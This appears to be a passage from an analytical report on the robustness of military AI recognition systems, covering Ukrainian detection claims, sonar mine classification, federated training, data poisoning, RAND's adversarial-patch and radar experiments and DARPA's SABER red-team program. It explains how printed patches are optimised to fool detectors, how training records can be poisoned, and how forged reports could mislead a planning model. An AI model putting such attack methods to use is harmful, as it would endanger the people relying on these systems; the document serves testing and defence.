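The count of misses is uncertain too, because nobody has a list of all enemy targets. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass in front of the cameras and analysts confirm 800 of them. If the software finds 560 of those 800, its measured recall is 70%. But the other 200 are the best hidden, and if the software finds only 20 of them, its true recall is 58% (580 of 1,000).

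Counting each vehicle once can also hide a weak detector. A vehicle that stays in view for four seconds appears in about 100 frames. If the software had an independent 1.2% chance of spotting it in each frame, it would find about 70% of such vehicles at least once. Real frames resemble each other, so the actual rate per frame must be higher than 1.2%, but the share of vehicles found is still a poor measure of performance on a single image. Single-image performance is the relevant measure for a drone that sees its target only briefly.

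Ukraine's Ministry of Defence earlier claimed in *Kateryna Chernohorenko* that the software detects 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. This is only a count, which could rise because the software improved, more drones flew or the software produced more false alarms.

To judge robustness, an outsider would need several figures that Ukraine has not published:

- false alarms per hour of video
- misses for each type of target, at different distances
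- results on equipment that was absent from the training data
- results in fog, snow and woodland, next to results in clear weather
- the previous version's score on the same footage

Digital State claims that the software can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light, but gives no detection rate. In a separate release, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said its engineers were still improving detection of camouflaged targets and targets in dense woods.

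The system can still be useful. People cannot watch 100,000 streams closely, and software that points them to even half of the targets could save many hours, provided that a person checks each detection. Secrecy may also be justified, since a table of misses by target type would show Russia which vehicles to hide and how. Even so, the 70% figure is not evidence of robustness.

### Unfamiliar conditions and the speed of updates

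A targeting model can fail outside the conditions it was trained on. In 2021 Defense One reported a US Air Force general's account of an experimental model that had learned to find a single missile in images taken at an oblique angle. When it received images of several missiles from another sensor, looking almost straight down, it was right only about 25% of the time, although its confidence in its answers was about 90%.

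That confidence is the more worrying number. If the model had become unsure, the software could have passed the images to a person. Because it stayed confident, a rule that showed officers only detections above, say, 80% confidence might have let most of the errors through. The general blamed the training data. Adding images from the second sensor would be the obvious remedy, but it would not prepare the model for a third. The account also covers one experiment rather than a system in service.

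The vehicles that Ukraine's models have to recognise change in appearance continually, as they acquire new armour, nets and paint. Suppose a model finds 80% of vehicles that look like those in its training data and 40% of those with a new appearance, and that the enemy changes the appearance of all its vehicles every 60 days. The average detection rate then depends on how quickly an updated model arrives.

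| Days from the change to the updated model | Average share found |
|---|---|
| 5 | 77% |
| 30 | 60% |
| 60 or more | 40% |

If the delay is 60 days or more, each update arrives after the enemy has changed its vehicles again. The delay includes the time needed to film and label the new vehicles, and for British companies it would also include the time Ukraine withholds the data.

The US Navy has reported a large cut in the time it takes to retrain models that detect mines. The table shows why faster retraining matters, but it doesn't follow that the retrained models find more mines or cope better with an unfamiliar seabed. To show that, the Navy would have to publish the detection and false-alarm rates of the old and new versions on the same unfamiliar data. Faster retraining can also do harm if the developers save time by testing less. Vasankari points out that new data and updates can invalidate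 earlier assurances about a model, so each version needs fresh tests.

### Mines in the Baltic and synthetic images

Vasankari's own experiment shows how hard recognition can be when real data are scarce. The Finnish Navy provided 1,299 sonar images from the Baltic Sea, which its specialists had sorted into mines, mine-like contacts, rocks and wrecks. He and his colleagues trained several image networks and two simpler classifiers. They then combined the best of them in a mixture of experts, where a further network decides how much weight each model gets for each image:

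$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{N}G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here E_i(x) is the output of model i for image x, and G(x)_i is its weight. If one model does well on wrecks and another on rocks, the combination can give more weight to the first on images of wrecks and to the second on images of rocks.

The researchers trained the models ten times, holding back a different tenth of the images each time. The best combination used three models and treated mines and mine-like contacts as one class, as naval procedure does. It classified 73.29% of the 1,299 images correctly. No single model did as well, but Vasankari judged the results too unreliable for operational use.

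He blames the small number of images and their quality. The system that processed the sonar data after a mission had reduced the images' resolution, and the recorded positions of the objects were imprecise. The Navy had done the expensive work of identifying each object but stored the results in a form that was poor for training, so better storage might help more than a better network.

This is an accuracy rate, unlike Ukraine's 70%, because it is calculated from right and wrong answers on a known set of images. But it combines errors with very different consequences. Mistaking a rock for a mine wastes a diver's time, while missing a mine can sink a ship. The score also may not hold for other waters, because the test images came from the same sonar and sea as the training images.

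When real images are scarce, developers can use synthetic ones. A computer draws a mine or a tank from a three-dimensional model, or a generative network produces the picture, and the developer can choose the angle, weather and background. This can provide labelled examples of a new vehicle before anyone has filmed it. Data augmentation, which the Finnish team used to enlarge its training set, by contrast makes altered copies of real images, for instance by rotating them, so it adds no new objects.

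The model may learn the style of the synthetic images. If every synthetic mine has a crisp shadow, the network may look for crisp shadows and miss a half-buried mine. This risk is greater when synthetic images far outnumber real ones, as in a training set with 1,000 real images and 99,000 synthetic ones. To reduce it, developers can give the real images more weight or use only real images in the last stage of training.

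Vasankari notes that other studies report higher accuracy with cleaner or synthetic data. The difference casts as much doubt on those studies as on his result, because synthetic test images may lack the clutter of a real seabed. His experiment compares kinds of model, so it doesn't measure how much synthetic images would have helped. A fair test would train one model on the real images alone and another on the real and synthetic images together, then compare them only on real images from a survey not used to train either model.

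### Federated training

Navies that cannot pool their sonar images could still train a model together. In federated training, each site keeps its data and shares only changes to the model:

1. A central server sends the current model to every site.
2. Each site trains it for a while on its own images.
3. The sites send back the new parameters.
4. The server averages them, giving more weight to sites with more data, and sends out the result.

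With K sites, n_k images at site k and n images in all, the standard method tries to minimise

$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w)$$

where w stands for the model's parameters and F_k(w) is the average loss at site k.

The method is almost the reverse of the one at Avengers Labs, where developers come to data kept in one place. It suits allies who will not let their images leave the country, and it usually involves sending much less data than sharing whole datasets would.

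Its main technical problem is that the sites' data differ. Suppose one navy has 9,000 images from the open sea and another has 1,000 from shallow water, and a parameter works best at 2 for the first navy and at 6 for the second. The average weighted by number of images is 2.4, which suits the first navy but may serve the second worse than a model trained only on its own images. Vasankari reviews several remedies, such as grouping sites with similar data, limiting how far each site's model may drift from the shared one, and letting each site adapt the shared model to its own data.

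Shared parameters can also leak information about the images used to train them. A site can add random noise to its updates, a technique called differential privacy, but more noise makes the model less accurate. Secure aggregation instead uses encryption so that the server can add up the updates without reading any single one. But the server then cannot easily inspect a suspicious-looking update, and one careless or compromised member could damage everyone's model.

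Vasankari recommends federated training for recognition models that allied nations would share. He bases this on a review of the method and an analysis of military needs, and reports no trial with military images. The 73.29% comes from ordinary training on one navy's data, so it does not show whether federated training across Baltic navies would do better. Those navies would be a sensible place to test it, because several countries search the same sea for mines.

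### Biased footage, decoys and poisoned records

Footage from a real war is realistic but gives a biased sample of the enemy, because drones fly where commanders expect to find something and people can label only what they can see. Successfully camouflaged targets therefore rarely appear in the dataset. According to a Euromaidan Press headline, DELTA verified 130,000 Russian targets in two months. This could supply many reliable labels, but only for targets that somebody had already found.

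Selection can also make a test score misleading. Suppose a model finds 75% of vehicles in the open and 25% of those in woodland. If nine-tenths of the vehicles in the test footage are in the open, its score is 70%. If the enemy then keeps half of its vehicles in woodland, the same model will find only 50% of them. Developers should report a separate score for each kind of terrain, so that a commander can estimate how well the model will perform given where the enemy currently puts its vehicles.

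A convincing dummy tank draws attention or fire in the field. If analysts then label it as a tank, the error enters the training data and makes the next version of the model more likely to mistake similar dummies for tanks.

The same mistake can also occur in the test data, which keeps the test from revealing it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 "tanks" in the held-back footage are decoys. A perfect model rejects all 100 and scores 90%, while a model that every decoy fools can score 100%, so the developers would deploy the worse model. To prevent this, developers must base some of the test labels on stronger evidence than the video, such as a captured vehicle, a second sensor or a soldier who reached the site. Footage from exercises with known decoys would also help.

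In data poisoning, the enemy deliberately tries to corrupt the training records, either by breaking into the database or, from outside, by controlling what the cameras see. Vasankari observes that an adversary could use unusual camouflage, behave differently in peacetime or publish misleading doctrine so that others collect the wrong data. He also cites research in which very small, targeted sets of examples changed the behaviour of language models. The amount needed to mislead a tank detector may be quite different, but the research is a reason not to assume that a few bad records among 5 million will have no effect.

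Several precautions take little work compared with collecting the footage. Developers can record where each image came from and who labelled it, and have a second person label a sample independently. They can retrain without one source of data and see whether the results change suspiciously. They can keep a small test set that few people can alter, and use it to compare each new version with the old one. The set will need new material as equipment changes, and it should include adversarial patches, which may be rare or absent in footage from the front.

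## Red teams that test military AI in the field

Footage from the front may contain few adversarial patches, so one job of a red team is to make them for developers to test models against. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) cites an official US definition of a red team as a group authorised to imitate an enemy's attacks to improve security. Researchers have fooled AI models many times, but mostly in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. A red team in the field has to make the same tricks work at a distance, in changing light and against a moving vehicle.

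### How a printed pattern misleads a detector

An object detector draws boxes around the objects it finds in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. It bases these on many small visual features, such as edges, textures and colours. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate how changing each part of a printed patch would affect the output, and adjust the patch until the detector gives the vehicle a low confidence score. The finished patch usually looks like colourful nonsense to a person. Altering an object, for example by giving a vehicle an unusual paint scheme, can mislead a detector in the same way.

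A patch that works on a screen can fail outdoors. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and sun, shade and glare change the printed colours further. The pattern looks narrower from the side and loses detail with distance. A patch that covers 40 by 40 pixels at 50 metres covers only 4 by 4 at 500 metres. Other sensors may not respond to the pattern, because a thermal camera records heat and a radar records reflected radio waves.

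The attacker can prepare for different views by choosing the pattern p that does the most damage on average:

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L\big(\theta,\ A(x,p,t),\ y\big)\right]$$

Here A(x, p, t) is the image x with the pattern p added as it would look under conditions t (a particular distance, angle and light). As before, L is the loss, θ the model's parameters and y the correct answer. A pattern that must work in many views is usually less effective in each one than a pattern made for that view alone.

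### RAND's Jeep in the desert

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation, examines how much of this threat would remain in a real operation. In its scenario, Blue uses AI to search for a valuable Red asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications, while Red tries to hide the asset. The study leaves decoys for later work. It also assumes that Red must alter physical objects or signals, because an intruder inside Blue's computers could launch more destructive attacks than changing a few pixels.

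The researchers first measured how well secrecy protects a model. They trained a small network that sorted tiny photographs into ten classes with 73% accuracy, then attacked it with FGSM, the one-step method.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| A full copy of the model | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
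| None of these | 18% |

Complete secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, and random guessing would score 10%. The researchers suspect that an attacker's substitute model closely resembled the original because the photographs were so uniform. Secrecy may therefore help more for a military model trained on unusual data. They still advise protecting the parameters and the training data, because an attacker has to spend more time and money for each fact they lack.

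They also tried keeping three spare models to replace a stolen one. Each spare could train on only a third of the data, which made it weaker. The spares' accuracy was 10% to 12% under the attack that left the original with 18%.

The researchers drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They designed patches with full knowledge of three detectors, which is the best case for an attacker. Patches added to images by computer cut detection almost to zero, but printed patches were much less effective. At about 100 feet, the printed patches could make a detector mark the Jeep as two objects. Above that height they stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

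Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Hiding an object from a high-flying aircraft might require a patch the size of a football field, and cheaper concealment often works better.

The conclusion is persuasive for surveillance from high altitude but less so for small drones and ground vehicles. A drone that steers itself into a target has to come within 100 feet of it, and a driverless truck may pass a patch at arm's length. The field test is also hard to generalise from because it used one vehicle, the study gives no detection rates for the printed patches, and two of the three detectors were not designed for desert scenes.

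The study also argues that even if a patch fooled the detector in 99% of video frames, Blue would correctly identify a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, which is doubtful because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If each error or success lasted three seconds, Blue would identify the vehicle about once every five minutes.

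### Crude interference and several sensors

In RAND's test of software that recognises speakers by their voices, crude methods of interference worked better than a sophisticated attack. Without interference, the software identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time.

| Change to the recording | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
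| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The researchers had designed the adversarial noise to fool a different kind of model, which turns speech into text, so the comparison is not quite fair. But the noise also stopped working when they played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. A red team should therefore try poor equipment and bad reception before more sophisticated attacks. Adversarial attacks may be becoming more effective, however. The study, from about 2022, cites a newer one that succeeded over the air 70% to 100% of the time, although in quiet laboratories.

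Using several sensors should make an attack harder, because a patch that fools a camera would not fool a radar, but the software still has to combine their data sensibly. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times. Each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

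Nobody had attacked the car, but an attack that only made a detector's labels unstable could have the same effect on similar software, even if every sensor registered the object. Testers should therefore measure the whole vehicle's behavior as well as its detector's output.

### Adversarial training for object detectors

Developers harden a detector by adding patches to its training images while keeping the correct boxes and labels. In the thorough version, which follows the min-max method, a program designs new patches against the current model throughout training. Another version uses a fixed collection of patches, which takes less computation.

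The thorough version needs a lot of computing. Suppose the program improves each patch in 20 steps and checks every step in five views. That adds 100 passes through the network for each training image, where ordinary training needs one, so a run that took a day would take more than three months. Reusing each patch on many images reduces the computing, but the model then trains against fewer attacks.

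Hardening can also lower accuracy on clean images, as it did for the image classifiers. Suppose an ordinary detector finds 80% of vehicles without patches and 20% of those with them, while a hardened one finds 76% and 60%. The hardened detector finds more vehicles overall only if more than one in eleven carries a patch. Even when fewer do, a commander might still prefer it if the enemy puts patches on its most dangerous vehicles.

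RAND's radar experiment is a simple example of such training. The researchers trained a detector to find and identify ten types of vehicle in radar images, then digitally added small metal reflectors, which appear as bright spots. They scored the detector from 0 to 100 using mean average precision, a combined measure of how well it locates and identifies objects.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57 |
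| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57 |
| Reflectors on the vehicles | 32 |
| Reflectors on the vehicles, after retraining on such images | 56 |

Retraining recovered 24 of the 25 lost points. But the test used the same kind of reflector as the training, in the same position at the centre of the vehicle, so the model may have learned only that a bright spot can have a vehicle around it. The researchers did not test larger reflectors or report the retrained model's score on scenes without reflectors, so it is unclear how far the protection extends and whether retraining reduced accuracy on those scenes.

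As with the image classifiers, training does not guarantee that a detector will withstand changes unlike those it was trained on. A detector trained to resist printed patches may still miss a vehicle under a net.

### From GARD to SABER

DARPA funded research on defences before it funded a red team. In 2019 it launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a program to develop defences that would withstand many kinds of attack. GARD produced Armory, a testbed that runs attacks and defences under repeatable conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes. It also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that IBM had started. These tools made it easier to compare defences, but they test models on stored data rather than on vehicles in the field.

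DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program will build a red team to assess ground and air vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. According to the agency's *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks in practice in operational settings, so the risks to military systems remain largely unknown. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes the program manager, Nathaniel Bastian, as saying that earlier work concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the records used for retraining.

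DARPA's program solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), divides 24 months into four stages: four months of preparation, nine on ground vehicles, nine on drones and two to finish. Each nine-month exercise includes four experiments, each a week long, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline. Bastian's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes each side's goals.

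| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Driverless ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| Program months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Planned location | Seattle, Washington | West Point, New York |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal cameras, GPS, lidar and radar | Cameras, perhaps thermal cameras |
| Blue team's measure | Average speed while driving itself to a goal | Share of missions completed |
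| Red team's aim | Reduce that speed | Make more missions fail |

An attacker can predict a ground vehicle's path fairly well but has to fool many sensors. A drone has fewer sensors, but it can approach from any direction, which makes a fixed patch harder to place.

DARPA does not name the ground vehicle in these documents. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective bidder assumes it will come from RACER, DARPA's off-road program, and DARPA does not correct this in its reply. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes four RACER vehicles searching for simulated enemies at Fort Knox in Kentucky. The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but a person had to approve any shot.

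If SABER uses these vehicles, measuring average speed would not detect an important danger. A deceived vehicle could drive at full speed and report a false target, which its operator might then approve. DARPA says the red team's effectiveness will also depend on a human supervisor's decisions, but it has not published a measure of those decisions.

### What the attackers may know

The solicitation states that the red team will start without passwords, hidden access to the sensors or a copy of the model. It will have to gain whatever access it needs. DARPA's answers to bidders add that the experiments will compare four levels of access. DARPA does not define them there, but the terms usually mean the following:

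- **White-box:** the attacker has a full copy of the model.
- **Grey-box:** the attacker knows part of it, such as the design or some of the training data.
- **Black-box:** the attacker cannot see inside the model but can observe its answers.
- **Hidden-box:** the attacker cannot observe even the answers.

This comparison could be SABER's most useful result for defenders. If an attack works only with a full copy of the model, the best response may be to guard the model better. If it works without any access, secrecy will not help, and the developers need to retrain the model, add another sensor or change how the vehicle operates. RAND found that the attacker's level of access made little difference on tiny photographs, but its attacker could alter every pixel. Limited access may hinder an attacker much more when the target is a moving vehicle with several sensors.

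DARPA also plans to test data poisoning. It does not guarantee that the blue team will train on the corrupted records, which is realistic because an enemy could not be sure of that either.

### How SABER scores an attack

SABER measures the red team's effectiveness, R, as

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θ sum to one and reflect how much each factor matters in the exercise. A cheap, quick attack that badly slows the vehicle therefore gets a high score. DARPA wants R to exceed the baseline by 10% in an exercise's second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

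The next table uses invented figures for a vehicle that averages 20 miles an hour without an attack. Performance has a weight of 0.5, and time and cost have 0.25 each.

| Attack | Speed under attack | P | T | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 mph | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.43 |
| More damaging | 8 mph | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.00 |
| Quicker and cheaper | 16 mph | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.00 |

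Both later attacks reach the 40% target, although one of them slows the vehicle no more than the baseline did. Counting both as meeting the target is reasonable for judging a red team, since an enemy can repeat an attack many times if it needs few resources. But a rise in R does not show how much an attack harms the vehicle, so DARPA would need to publish P separately.

For the drone exercise, Bastian lists mission failure rate as the measure under attack. Using that rate as P in the formula would give a more damaging attack a lower score, so P should be the success rate under attack.

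DARPA hypothesizes that a red team with the new tools will assess a system more effectively than one without them. The planned comparison cannot quite test this, because the team also gets to know the vehicle over nine months and might improve by 40% through practice alone. Having the same team repeat the original attacks in the ninth month would help separate the effect of the tools from that of practice.

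### Contracts, but no public results

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports SABER contracts of $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million for BAE Systems. The award notice for BAE, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), gives the exact sum as $3,888,370 and the date as February 1. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner. The three disclosed awards total about $12.6 million.

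DARPA told bidders that making the blue team's systems more robust was outside SABER's scope, although the red team would share its findings with the systems' developers. Repairing the weaknesses that SABER finds will therefore require other funding. In its announcement, Kitware nevertheless promised techniques to protect against attacks, and the magazine's headline also mentions defence.

DARPA has published no results from SABER as of early October 2026, though some tests may have taken place. It told bidders to expect work to start in early November 2025, which would have put the first experiment in March 2026. If the 24 months began with BAE's contract instead, the first experiment was due in June. Outsiders may never see details of any tests, because SABER is a Secret-level program and DARPA must approve any publication.

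### Turning a failure into training data

A red-team exercise can supply the record of misses that combat footage lacks, because the red team knows where it put every patch and when each attack began. The blue team's developers could use this knowledge in five steps:

1. Record what every sensor received, which version of the model was running, what it reported and what the vehicle did.
2. Replay the recording to the same model. If the model makes the same mistake, retraining may help. If it does not, the fault may lie in the timing, the hardware or the way the software combines the sensors.
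3. Create variations with other patterns, distances and light, and retrain on them together with ordinary data.
4. Test the new version on clean data, on the recorded attack and on variations it has not met.
5. Give the new version to the red team, with enough time to design fresh attacks against it.

Developers under pressure may test only by replaying the recorded attack, which overstates the improvement. In the following invented results, each attack had 100 runs before retraining and 100 after.

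| Attack | Vehicle stopped before retraining | Vehicle stopped after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded patches | 40 | 2 |
| New patches of the same kind | 40 | 15 |
| The best attack designed against the current version | 40 | 32 |

Retraining appears to have removed 95% of the danger in the first row but 20% in the last row, which is closest to what an adaptive enemy would do. RAND's radar score of 56 belongs in the first row. Go programs that beat familiar attackers but lost to retrained ones show that the difference can be large in practice.

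The speed of the response to an attack also matters. Zhang and colleagues at RAND estimate that engineers need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and only hours to send it out as a software update. The time it takes to notice an attack is much less predictable. They say protecting a model against one known attack is often trivial, so the enemy may get to use each trick only once, though a single use can be enough if the hidden vehicle is a missile launcher.

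Even a careful retest leaves open how many weaknesses nobody has found. Two independent red teams could provide a rough estimate by the method biologists use to count fish. If the first team finds a weaknesses, the second finds b and m of these are the same, the total is roughly

$$N\approx\frac{ab}{m}$$

Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 15, with 5 in common. The estimated total is 60, and together they have found 30, so about half remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both teams find mostly the obvious weaknesses, because that increases the overlap. SABER plans one combined red team whose members share everything. This should produce stronger attacks, but it rules out comparing the findings of separate teams.

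### What the Army tested at Project Convergence

Project Convergence, the large experiment at Fort Irwin where the Army tried COA-GPT in July 2026, included a good deal of security work. It centred on Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform of more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Officials told Axios that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, and that scanning continues afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the platform's cyber defences over the previous year.

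The simulated forces, by contrast, could best support the stress test by supplying large amounts of network traffic, the officer in charge of the simulation says in a U.S. Army article by Nina Borgeson. His team could raise or lower the number of messages as needed. It was still working on simulating poor and interrupted connections more realistically, and he hoped that by the next experiment it would add a fuller model of "non-kinetic effects", which normally include jamming and cyberattacks.

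Neither account mentions an attack on an AI model through altered images, false reports or corrupted training data. The public evidence supports the claim that the Army tested the network and its software, but it does not show whether the models would withstand deception. The Army may have tested that in secret or left it for later.

A forged report shows why the two kinds of test differ. Suppose an enemy uses a captured radio to report twenty tanks in an empty valley. The network delivers the message because its format is correct, and the planning application passes every scan because it contains no malicious code. The model then recommends sending the reserve to the wrong place. To test for this, the Army could give a planning model the same battle twice, once with accurate reports and once with several false ones, and compare the plans. It would also need to record whether the staff noticed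 the deception. More than 100 assessors were already at Fort Irwin to record results.
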